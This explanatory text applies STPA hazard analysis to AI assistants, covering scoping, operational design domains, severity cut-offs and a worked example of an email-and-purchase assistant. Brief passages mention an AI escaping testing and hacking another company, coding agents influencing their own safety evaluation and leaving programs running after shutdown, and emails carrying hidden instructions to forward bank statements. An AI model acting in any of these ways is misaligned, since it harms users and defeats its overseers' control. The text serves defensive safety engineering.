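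A constraint can be enforceable even when compliance is imperfect. Aircraft sometimes violate minimum separation, but the constraint is still useful because controllers can measure the distance between aircraft and steer them apart before they collide. A constraint that every sentence an assistant produces must be true can't be enforced this way, because checking each sentence as the assistant produces it would take a second system that already had all the answers. The truth constraint would also forbid the assistant to write fiction.

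An enforceable constraint refers to something the operator can check. For example, the assistant must not present a dose, price or legal deadline as settled unless it matches a current source, and must tell the user when it has no such source. Engineers can still choose how the assistant finds and compares sources. Some falsehoods will still get through because the source is wrong, and the operator will need the other two levels of constraint to deal with them.

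## Limiting which uses the analysis covers

A constraint on doses, prices and legal deadlines covers only a few of the things people ask an assistant about. Nobody could write an equally precise constraint for every use, so analysts have to choose which uses to cover. They make this choice separately from deciding where to draw the system boundary. Two teams could both draw the boundary around the product, and one might analyse only questions about medicines and the other only questions about purchases.

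### Analysing one task

The narrowest choice is a single task, such as the calendar agent's. Doshi and colleagues did not test their claim that precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent, but three of them later took part in a study that supports it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety and security of AI agents, looking for rules precise enough to check an agent's actions against. One such rule is "The agent cannot cancel a flight that has already been flown". A rule against fulfilling "anything unsafe" is too vague to check unless someone defines "unsafe".

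None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, while five of the 25 for narrower agents did. A narrow scope makes precise rules possible, but most of the narrow benchmarks still lacked them. Researchers may also have been able to write more rules than the benchmarks contain.

Precise rules are useful because engineers can enforce many of them in ordinary code, outside the model. For example, code can check that a ticket belongs to the user before the agent cancels it. Hong and colleagues examined the requirements for three narrow agents and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Code could not enforce a ban on making up information, which is one of an assistant's most important requirements.

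Analysing a single task also keeps the first step of STPA short. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, analysed a language system that reads managers' weekly reports and flags problems that may affect several customers. They needed only four losses and eight hazards. One loss was that the company fails to identify a valid risk, which is easy to state because the system's only job is to find such risks. Even so, the later steps produced 155 loss scenarios and more than 100 mitigations. When Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA tool on an agent for medical records, the tool generated 5,138 candidate requirements, of which they examined a random 4%. Analysing every use of an assistant in this detail would be infeasible.

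The most widely used assistants are general-purpose, so an analysis of a calendar agent reveals little about them. OpenAI alone reports more than a billion active users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models. It recommends deliberately limiting what agents can do. That is good advice for a company deciding what to build, but it doesn't help an analyst whose company has already released a general-purpose assistant.

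Analyzing each task separately can also miss hazards that arise between tasks. An assistant might learn about a medical appointment while managing a user's calendar, then mention it a week later in a message it drafts to the user's colleague. Emotional dependence may build up over conversations about homework, recipes and loneliness without appearing in any single task.

A vague analysis of everything protects hardly anyone. "The assistant must not cause harm" covers every use but changes nothing in the design. A precise analysis of questions about doses could protect the parent and child, and the team can then move on to another task. The developer can also give the assistant only the tools each task needs, so that the product more closely matches what was analysed. The analysts therefore have good reason to start with single tasks, but not to stop there. They should list the tasks they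 have not covered, and the developer should not cite an analysis of one task as evidence that the whole assistant is safe.

### Declaring an operational design domain

A developer can instead describe the conditions under which the assistant is meant to work properly, which engineers call its operational design domain. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car's domain might be motorways in clear weather, excluding city streets and snow. The driving definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as road and traffic features. The domain describes limits because nobody could list every situation a car might meet. Experts usually write it early in development, although *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it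 from data.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. She argues that without a defined domain, general-purpose models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle. A model intended for many fields would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

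Khlaaf describes a domain using five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data or money. In one example, the application is health, the hazard arises in the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data under-represent some groups, so a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin.

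The categories are useful prompts, but they don't limit the analysis much. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all of them and consider how they interact, and choosing just one main entry from each already gives more than 100,000 combinations. Some categories, such as race, also don't restrict use in the way that "motorways only" restricts where a car may drive, because the developer isn't going to limit the product to users of one race. Others are broad, such as "human health", which includes questions about both sunscreen and overdoses.

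A domain can limit an analysis only if the developer can specify, detect and enforce it. Researchers have since tried to do all three for language models, mostly in products with a narrow purpose.

**Specifying the domain.** Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a mathematical definition. Let *F* be the set of responses that the developer wants to forbid because they are off-topic and risky. A model is certified at level ε if, for every possible prompt *x* and every response *y* in *F*,

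P(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε

A developer can restrict an assistant to a permitted domain by training a small second model only on text from that domain. The main model generates a response, and the system rejects it if the main model assigns it a much higher probability than the small model does. An attacker has little influence over the small model because it never receives the user's prompt.

Nobody can list everything in *F*, so Emde and colleagues tested the method on a finite sample of off-topic responses. The limit also applies to each response separately. There are countless ways to word the same advice on tax fraud, and even if each wording is very unlikely, the chance of getting the advice in some form may not be small.

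Tighter limits also make the system reject more correct answers, which lowered its score on a set of medical questions. The unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with ε at one in 100,000 and to 47.7% with ε at one in 10 billion.

Emde and colleagues also describe a problem with judging a response without its question. A tax assistant can reasonably answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but a system that checks only the response might also allow that answer when someone asks how often to shower.

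**Detecting when a request is outside it.** Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models instructions for 21 assistants with a limited purpose, such as helping bank customers. They tested whether each model accepted relevant questions and refused off-topic ones, including some disguised as relevant. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
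|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Newer models have replaced these, and the best already did well in 2025. But the test mostly avoided borderline cases. The off-topic questions came from exams in other subjects, and the researchers kept a relevant question only if all three annotators agreed it was relevant. A real user might ask an assistant that books medical appointments whether a headache can wait until Thursday, which is partly about booking and partly about diagnosis. Lei and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

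The usual way to enforce a limit on uses is a gate that screens each request. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, uses one in an assistant for scientists who submit structures. According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), the gate accepts greetings and questions about submissions, and rejects sales pitches and job applications. This is a fairly easy case because the assistant's purpose is narrow and a mistake rarely hurts anyone. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes another gate, warns that wrongful rejections may be more common for some topics and groups of users than for others.

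The developer must also decide what happens outside the domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes the domain one layer in a safety argument for AI agents, and leaving the domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on it. In its example, a robot could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars the robot from it at certain hours. The system then cuts the robot's plan back to what the domain permits.

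The equivalent for an assistant is usually a refusal, which is not always safe. If someone tells a shopping assistant that they have taken an overdose, the message is far outside its domain, but "I can only help with orders" would be a terrible reply. The definition of the domain should therefore list the few things the assistant must do even outside it.

Almost no request is off-topic for a general-purpose assistant, so a domain based on topics would exclude very little. Limits on actions are more promising. For example, software can check exactly whether an email is going to someone in the user's contacts, however the user phrased the request. But such limits don't cover the assistant's answers, so they wouldn't protect the parent asking about a dose.

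### Relying on a usage policy

Many developers publish a policy that forbids certain uses. The analysis still has to cover those uses because they are part of the environment, where analysts have to assume the worst case. Someone frightened by a lump may ask for a diagnosis even if the policy forbids it, and may never have read the policy.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines it similarly and includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Many general-purpose assistants are not in the high-risk category, but the same reasoning applies to them.

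Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. If a company advertises an assistant that can help with anything, it will struggle to argue that a request for medical advice was unintended. If it forbids medical advice, such requests are still easy to foresee, so the analysts have to cover them in both cases.

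Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that attracted wide media attention when it suggested toxic recipes to people who had entered toxic ingredients. The hazard was that the tool could present a poisonous recipe as a meal, and a rule against entering such ingredients would not have removed it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform that includes a language model only to answer questions about the platform's settings and documentation. A user might still ask the model to recommend a treatment. The framework explicitly includes such requests in testing, since even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms.

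A usage policy is still useful because engineers can refer to it when deciding which requests the assistant should refuse, and the company can cite it when suspending an account. Analysts can count these measures as controls to the extent that the company enforces them. They can also use foreseeability to decide which forbidden uses to analyze in detail, as long as they record the others as exclusions. But a hazard such as "the user violates the policy" would put the problem back in the environment. "The assistant recommends a treatment although the developer has not validated the assistant for that use" is better, because the developer can do something about it.

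### Selecting uses from data

Records of what people ask give a more realistic picture of use than a policy does. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Nearly 80% of use fell into three groups: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%. Anthropic's 2025 study of how people use Claude for support and companionship found that these emotional conversations made up 2.9% of the total.

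An analysis of only the three largest groups would cover almost 80% of use but miss many of the conversations in which someone might become dependent on the assistant. Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025 was nearly 50 million a day.

Frequency is a poor guide because it is only one of three things that determine expected harm. Suppose a use makes up a fraction *f* of messages, a message of that kind leads to a loss with probability *q*, and the loss has severity *s*. Its contribution to the expected harm per message is *f* × *q* × *s*. With invented numbers:

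| Use | *f* | *q* | *s* | Expected harm per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.00000001 |
| Asking about a dose | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Questions about doses are 100 times rarer in this example but contribute 100 times as much expected harm. In practice, analysts seldom know *q*, and STPA does not require it, but they can usually tell that a wrong dose is more severe than a badly worded email.

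Estimates of how common a use is also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI's estimate of possible emotional attachment is one-fifth as large when measured as a share of messages instead of weekly users. Categories can also be too coarse. Chatterji and colleagues put health in the same category as fitness, beauty and self-care, so the parent's question would be counted with requests for a skincare routine.

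Usage data also cover only past use. Few people ask an assistant to buy a train ticket before it can, so the data are least useful just before the release of a new tool. They contain little information about people outside the conversation, such as a pensioner whom the user is trying to defraud.

Data are better for finding uses the team had not thought of and for writing realistic test conversations. The team can then choose which uses to analyse by the worst loss each could lead to, and deliberately include some rare ones.

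### Starting from a reference model

Analysts can also start from hazards already identified for a whole class of products. Charnetzki and Pomales built a reference model of this kind for systems that answer from retrieved documents, as part of work on testing generative AI for the US Department of Defense. They found that starting from scratch was difficult and slow even for experts, and that long lists of hazards overwhelmed the managers and users they consulted.

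Their model follows a simple chain in which a user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts or decides, and harm may follow. Six hazard scenarios arise along this chain, each with questions that help a team adapt it to its own product. In slightly simplified form:

| Scenario | A question for the team |
|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | Is the system for public use? |
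| A user engages in unauthorised use | Which activities must a person do? |
| The system generates unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Are queries likely to touch on sensitive topics? |
| Unacceptable output goes undetected | How will users judge its quality? |
| The user cannot correct unacceptable output | What fallbacks are there? |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Must a person review and approve the output? |

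The model includes misuse from the start, so a team using it can't leave out a use just because the policy forbids it. For most scenarios, it also includes several suggested kinds of test, which helps a deployer who can test the finished product but can't inspect the language model inside it.

The chain only partly fits a general-purpose assistant. It puts a human action or decision between the output and the harm, but an agent that sends an email can disclose a secret before any person acts or decides. It also starts from a single query, so it has no obvious place for dependence that builds up over months. Analysts would need to add both cases. They would also need to reword some scenarios, such as the user relying too much on the system, as STPA hazards.

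With those additions, a reference model could cover the uses that single-task analyses leave out. The team could analyse doses and payments in detail and apply the general scenarios to everything else. The analysis of those other uses would be less precise, but they would get some scrutiny. Charnetzki and Pomales were still piloting their method in September 2025, and they don't report whether teams that start from the six scenarios find more hazards than teams that start without them. A ready-made list might also discourage a team from looking for other scenarios.

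## Shortening the lists of losses and hazards

Even a team that limits the uses its analysis covers can end up with more losses and hazards than anyone can review. One analysis of a small chatbot that recommends hiking trails produced more than a thousand hazards. Leveson and Thomas set no hard limit on either list, but they suggest combining system-level hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Longer lists take more work to review and make omissions harder to notice.

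### How a trail chatbot produced 1,159 hazards

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed a customised version of ChatGPT that searches the trail database of the hiking site AllTrails. A user might ask it for dog-friendly trails near a certain town. As far as the researchers knew, its only safeguards were ChatGPT's own and the developers' written instructions. They deliberately chose an everyday product that seemed harmless.

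The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help with the first step of STPA. They prompted it to suggest stakeholders, including indirect and less common ones, and ended up with 20, including users, developers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They turned what the stakeholders value into 145 losses, then looked for hazards that could lead to each loss and found 1,159 in total.

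The list grows this fast because each stage multiplies the one before:

20 stakeholders × 7.25 losses per stakeholder × 8 hazards per loss ≈ 1,160 hazards

At these rates, one more stakeholder would add about 58 hazards. Many would be duplicates, because the same condition can lead to several losses. GPT-4o helped merge similar hazards while a person supervised the level of detail, and 50 hazards remained.

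Fifty hazards is still at least five times the number Leveson and Thomas recommend, and more than the researchers could use. They found 10 to 15 possible controls per hazard, so covering all 50 would have meant considering at least 500 controls, and they took only three hazards forward.

Finding hazards for all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a fast-growing literature on using language models for STPA in this way, where the model proposes a wide range of candidates and the engineer judges them. This makes long lists more likely, because generating candidates now takes almost no time or money, while judging them takes an engineer as long as before.

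### What was on the list

Some of the entries that Hong and colleagues give as examples would not pass the handbook's tests for losses and hazards. In slightly shortened form, with possible replacements:

| Entry | Listed as | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of personalization | Loss | It is a missing feature | A user spends a day on an unsuitable trail |
| Inaccuracy of information | Loss | It is a state of the system | A hiker gets lost or injured |
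| System lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback | Hazard | It is a missing safeguard | The chatbot keeps recommending a trail that users have reported as closed |
| System lacks a way for users to withdraw consent | Hazard | It is a missing safeguard | The chatbot uses the data of someone who no longer consents |

A user may value personalization, so a lack of it arguably counts as a loss under the handbook's broad definition. But the hazard linked to this loss, that the system "does not support user customization", nearly restates the loss, so the link adds nothing to the analysis.

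Listing the missing dashboard as a hazard causes a more practical problem. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the system must have a dashboard, which commits the design to one solution before anyone has considered the alternatives. In the later steps of STPA, the researchers found their first monitoring plan naive because nothing ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly. A dashboard that nobody reads would satisfy the constraint even if the chatbot kept sending people to a closed trail.

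Other entries were more useful. One hazard was that the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Their main argument for broad lists is that the harms companies call "unintended consequences" are only harms that nobody anticipated, and that often somebody could have. Listing indirect stakeholders and minor losses gives developers a chance to anticipate such harms while the design is still easy to change.

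The argument is strongest for products that would otherwise get no hazard analysis. But the study has only one example and no comparison with a shorter analysis, so it cannot show that anyone needed 1,159 candidates to find the few good ones. A park ranger might have raised sensitive areas and bad weather within minutes. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the harms they found were minor or far-fetched, and that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They want developers to judge which entries matter, so developers would still have to shorten the list.

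### Grouping hazards and refining them later

Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a few abstract hazards and splitting them into sub-hazards later if needed. Suppose a team has listed a wrong dose, a wrong deadline for an appeal and an outdated price as separate hazards. It could combine them into one hazard: "the assistant presents a false or outdated fact as settled to someone who could foreseeably act on it". The team can restore the three entries as sub-hazards when engineers need to know which facts to check and against which source.

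Grouping works well when one constraint covers everything in the group. But teams tend to overlook a harm that is grouped with a more prominent one and needs a different control. The trail hazard, for example, combines harm to hikers with harm to birds nesting beside the path. Checking the weather forecast would help protect the hikers but not the birds, yet a team that added this check could easily mark the whole hazard as dealt with.

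Traceability offers some protection when hazards are combined. The combined hazard should trace to both injury and environmental damage, and the team should not close it until a constraint addresses each loss. The team should also keep the original entries under the group so that a reviewer can see which ones were combined.

Failures to act are easy to lose when entries are grouped to shorten the list. For example, "The assistant gives no emergency instructions to a user who has described an overdose" does not belong in a group about false statements, because the assistant may have said nothing false. It needs its own entry, even if that makes the list slightly longer.

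### Ranking losses and starting with a few

Ranking keeps every loss on the list but sets the order in which the team addresses them, so a team that runs out of time never reaches the losses at the bottom. These are likely to include gradual or disputed losses, such as emotional dependence, and losses borne by people who had no say in the ranking. A ranking based only on how badly each person is hurt also ignores how many people are hurt.

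Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found for coding agents inside an AI company. Estimating severity and likelihood would require operational data and models of the consequences, neither of which is public, and they argue that numbers produced without these would look more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to developers who have incident and monitoring records.

However, they concentrate on two of their six losses: intellectual property, and human control over the company's infrastructure and code. This choice follows from their subject, loss of control, but it did little to shorten the analysis, because all eight hazards trace to at least one of the two losses. Keeping only human control would have removed one hazard, that the AI works on problems beyond its validated range. Keeping only intellectual property would have removed two: that the AI influences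 its own safety evaluation, and that technical dependencies prevent a safe shutdown.

Shortening the list of losses removes few hazards when the losses are so broad that each hazard leads to several of them. It removes more when different losses have different causes, as they often do for a public assistant. For example, a wrong dose can injure a child, while an email can reveal a medical appointment without injuring anyone. A team that began with only death and injury could leave the email out of its first analysis.

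Postponing some losses is acceptable if a second analysis covers them before release. The team should therefore record when it will analyse them and who is responsible. If the company releases the assistant without a second analysis, the record should list the postponed losses as exclusions.

### Working at a high level of abstraction

A team can also use a simpler model of the system, which leaves fewer places to look for hazards. Carlucci and colleagues modelled an AI company as only three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. Together, these had seven control actions, such as shutting down the agent or changing its permissions.

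The fourth step of STPA produced about 250 loss scenarios for this model. Carlucci and colleagues, who generated them with the help of a language model, found them far too detailed for such a simple model. They used a separate instance of the language model to group the scenarios into general types. They report about 30 types, although their table lists 35.

In one type, a controller assumes somebody else is responsible for a problem. This covers both an engineer who does not correct an agent doing its task wrongly and a safety team that does not shut down an agent producing harmful output. The general description makes the common cause easy to see, but the two cases may need different remedies. A company that clarified the safety team's duties might leave the engineer's unclear.

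Abstraction tends to drop harms that depend on a detail, such as an assistant storing the wrong child's weight in its memory. Carlucci and colleagues kept some specific scenarios in their reduction. Five of the 35 types apply to only one unsafe control action, including one in which programs the agent started keep running after someone shuts the agent down. But Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they treat the 35 types as candidates, not a complete list.

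They also shortened the list after writing out the 250 scenarios, so a reviewer with the full set could check what the shorter list left out. Simplifying in the first step leaves no such record. If the team's description of the assistant does not mention memory, for example, nobody writes down the hazard of the wrong weight.

### Severity cut-offs in law and policy

A severity cut-off excludes any loss below a certain size. It produces a short list that is easy to defend, especially if the cut-off comes from a law.

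California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, contains such a figure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must meet three conditions:

- **Size:** the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- **Number of events:** the harm would arise from a single incident.
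- **Kind of behaviour:** the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

A wrong dose for one child would be a single incident, but the harm is far too small to count and involves none of the listed kinds of behaviour. Leaving it out is reasonable for a law meant mainly to make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The omission does not mean that smaller harms are unimportant. Elsewhere the law sets a lower threshold, requiring a developer to report an incident if it loses control of a model and this injures one person.

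The definition has already changed once. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted version halved that number but covers only a single incident. The definition may change again, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI requested a stronger law after its models escaped testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

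The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has no minimum number of victims. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that companies signing the code must assess:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control over a model
3. large-scale cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

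Companies must also look for other risks, such as risks to public mental health, privacy and economic security. The chapter treats a model's number of users as a possible source of risk, so it can cover harms that are small for each person but widespread.

However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The hazard of giving a wrong dose might not qualify, no matter how many children it affected, because older models can also give one. An analyst who copied only the four named risks would leave out even more, including most harm to individual users.

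Researchers have not agreed on where to draw the line either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for advanced AI, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. It finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. One definition it discusses covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This omits the psychological harm that might result from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

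They also ask whether, under such a threshold, a wrong goal that a model was trained towards becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

STPA separates hazards from losses because a hazard is the same system state however large the damage. For example, the hazard "the assistant confirms a user's false belief" could lead to one person's breakdown or, if the user runs a power station, to a disaster. If a severity cut-off removes the breakdown from the list of losses, the hazard stays listed only if someone on the team has thought of the power station.

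### Small harms that add up

The greatest weakness of a per-event cut-off is that it does not account for how often events happen. If event *i* causes harm *s*ᵢ, the total harm is the sum of *s*ᵢ over all events, but an analysis with cut-off *T* includes only the events for which *s*ᵢ is greater than *T*. If no event exceeds the cut-off, the analysis counts zero harm whether there are ten events or ten million.

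Suppose that parents ask an assistant 10 million questions a year about children's medicines, and that one answer in 100,000 leads to a serious injury. Suppose also that the assistant has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an accident that seriously injures 1,000 people. These figures are invented, but they show the effect of a cut-off like California's:

| Event | Expected events per year | Serious injuries per event | Expected injuries per year | Injuries counted with a cut-off of more than 50 per event |
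|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Large accident | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The analysis would count the accident and ignore the wrong doses, although the wrong doses are expected to injure ten times as many people.

Catastrophes like this accident still deserve special attention. A thousand casualties at once could overwhelm the local hospitals, and a much larger catastrophe might leave nobody able to recover. Averages are also least reliable for events that have never happened. But these reasons do not justify leaving the wrong doses off the list.

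It can also be hard to tell what counts as one event. If an agent acting without human oversight cheats 600,000 people out of $2,000 each, the losses total $1.2 billion. An investigator might count this as one fraud, while the victims would probably count 600,000 separate thefts. SB 53 doesn't define the word "incident" on its own. The earlier draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have covered such a fraud more clearly.

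A team that needs a cut-off can apply it to annual totals as well as to single events. For example, it could keep any hazard that might seriously injure more than 50 people at once or over a year. The wrong doses would then stay on the list. The team does not need to know the exact injury rate, only whether it is below the cut-off. With 10 million questions a year, 50 injuries is one per 200,000 questions. If the team cannot show that the true rate is lower, it should keep the hazard.

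A cut-off based on annual totals works only if the team groups related hazards first. If the 100 injuries were spread evenly over ten medicines and the team listed each medicine separately, every entry would have ten injuries a year and fall below the cut-off. A single entry for wrong doses would include all 100 and be well above it.

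## Worked example: a personal assistant that can send email and make purchases

Suppose a company offers a personal assistant that can talk about any topic, remember past conversations, read and send email from the user's account, and buy things with a saved card. The thresholds and workload figures in this example are only illustrative.

These features are ordinary for 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), "dots" are agents that keep working between conversations, and users decide which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, lists a wallet in which users can store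 a card and approve purchases.

The analysis depends heavily on what the assistant can do without asking. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes a dot that began with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for more as tasks required it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents for businesses, states that actions that change data need human approval by default, though an agent's author can change this setting. The fictional assistant also asks before it sends an email or spends money. Users can turn these requests off, and the analysts assume that some have done so because STPA plans for the worst case.

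### Stakeholders and losses

The team identifies six stakeholders:

| Stakeholder | What they value | Losses they could bear |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Health, relationships, money, privacy and timely help | L-1 to L-6 |
| People who receive its messages | Honest messages and freedom from threats | L-2, L-3, L-5 |
| People the user looks after or writes about | Health and privacy | L-1, L-4 |
| Shops and operators of other outside websites | Genuine orders, bookings and claims | L-3 |
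| The user's bank | Payments that customers do not dispute | L-3 |
| The company | Revenue, reputation and legal standing | None in this analysis |

The company's own losses go into the log of exclusions. Almost every hazard would trace to a loss of reputation, as in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, so including that loss would not help rank the findings.

| Loss | Who bears it | Threshold | Period |
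|---|---|---|---|
| L-1: death or injury | The user, someone in their care, or someone the user attacks | They die or need medical treatment | One month |
| L-2: lasting psychological harm | The user, or someone who receives a message | Distress or dependence disrupts their sleep, work or relationships for at least two weeks | Three months |
| L-3: financial loss | The user, a recipient, a shop or the bank | They are more than $25 out of pocket in total | 90 days |
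| L-4: disclosure of private information | The person the information is about | Someone they would not have told learns about their health, sex life, money or whereabouts | From the moment the recipient can read it |
| L-5: a right or opportunity lost through reliance on false information | The user or a recipient | They cannot get back what they lost, or a close equivalent | One year |
| L-6: loss of useful service | The user | They go without help they legitimately needed | Until the need has passed |

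The threshold for L-3 applies to the total over 90 days, so a dozen overcharges of $3 would count.

### What lies outside the product

The team draws the boundary around the product. Inside are the model, its instructions and filters, the stored memories, the email and purchasing tools, the approval screen, and the staff who monitor them. For everything outside, the team writes down a worst case:

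| Outside the boundary | Worst case to plan for |
|---|---|
| The user | Believes every answer and approves requests without reading them |
| Incoming email | Contains hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements |
| People who receive messages | Act on them immediately |
| Shops and other websites | Show a price without the renewal terms |
| The email provider and the bank | Let through every message and payment |
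| The company's senior managers | Leave a faulty version running |

The boundary is hardest to place where the assistant connects to other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's overview of its business agents, the data an agent can reach depend partly on permissions in the systems it connects to. The team therefore puts the assistant's requests for access inside the boundary and the email provider's permissions outside.

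A similar question would arise if users could text the assistant. OpenAI sends and receives dots' texts through another company, Linq, and reports extensive security testing as part of the partnership. The fictional company could choose such a supplier and test its service but couldn't run its network, so the choice of supplier would belong inside the boundary and the network outside.

### Eight hazards

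The team settles on eight hazards, which is within the limit of seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas suggest:

| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| H-1: the assistant presents a false or outdated fact as settled to someone who could foreseeably act on it | L-1, L-3, L-5 |
| H-2: the assistant supplies instructions or goods for causing serious injury to someone who has shown signs of planning it | L-1 |
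| H-3: the assistant gives no emergency instructions to a user who describes a danger to life | L-1, L-6 |
| H-4: over a month, the assistant repeatedly presents itself as a substitute for other people or confirms a user's false beliefs | L-1, L-2 |
| H-5: the assistant reveals personal information to someone the person concerned would not have told | L-1, L-4 |
| H-6: the assistant commits the user to a payment whose terms the user does not know or has not accepted | L-3 |
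| H-7: the assistant threatens an outsider, or misleads them about who is contacting them or what that person wants | L-2, L-3, L-5 |
| H-8: the assistant leaves a legitimate request undone without telling the user in time to find another way | L-3, L-5, L-6 |

H-5 traces to death or injury because the assistant could reveal someone's address to a violent former partner. H-8 traces to financial loss because a user who wrongly thinks the assistant has paid a bill may owe a late fee.

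H-2 shows why the team analyses the whole product and not each tool separately. Suppose a user tells the assistant on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday asks it to order four boxes of painkillers. A shopping agent without access to Monday's conversation would have no sign of the risk, and a chatbot without a payment card could not place the order. This assistant can place the order and also has the information that should stop it from doing so.

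H-7 combines fraudulent emails with bookings that nobody means to keep. If the assistant reserves tables at four restaurants while the user decides, it misleads three of them about what the user wants. The team keeps both original entries under H-7 because a filter for fraudulent emails would not prevent the extra bookings.

Three of the hazards began with wordings that the team rejected:

| Hazard | First wording | Why the team rejected it |
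|---|---|---|
| H-4 | The user becomes dependent on the assistant | The user is outside the boundary, and dependence is a loss |
| H-5 | A malicious email takes control of the assistant | This is only one cause. The assistant could also misjudge what a recipient already knows |
| H-6 | The assistant buys something without the user's approval | This describes a missing safeguard, and a user can approve a payment without knowing its terms |

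Inverting the first wording of H-6 gives a constraint that an approval screen could satisfy without preventing L-3. Suppose the screen shows a one-month trial for $12 but omits the renewal at $40 a month. The user approves the trial and pays $92 within 90 days. The final wording of H-6 covers this case because the user never knew the renewal terms.

### Constraints and the conflicts between them

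The team inverts each hazard to get a preventive constraint, and adds another for cases in which the hazard occurs anyway:

| | To prevent the hazard | If it occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-1 | The assistant must present a fact that someone could act on as settled only if a current source supports it | The company must correct the fact before the person is likely to act |
| SC-2 | The assistant must not supply the means of serious injury to someone who has shown signs of planning it | The company must try to stop any delivery and get help to whoever is in danger |
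| SC-3 | The assistant must give emergency instructions to any user who describes a danger to life | The assistant must give them in its next message |
| SC-4 | The assistant must not repeatedly present itself as a substitute for other people or confirm false beliefs | The company must interrupt the pattern and offer the user a way to reach human help |
| SC-5 | The assistant must reveal personal information only to people the person concerned would have told | The company must inform that person and ask the recipient to delete the information |
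| SC-6 | The assistant must commit the user only to payments whose terms the user knows and has accepted | The user must learn of the payment while they can still cancel it |
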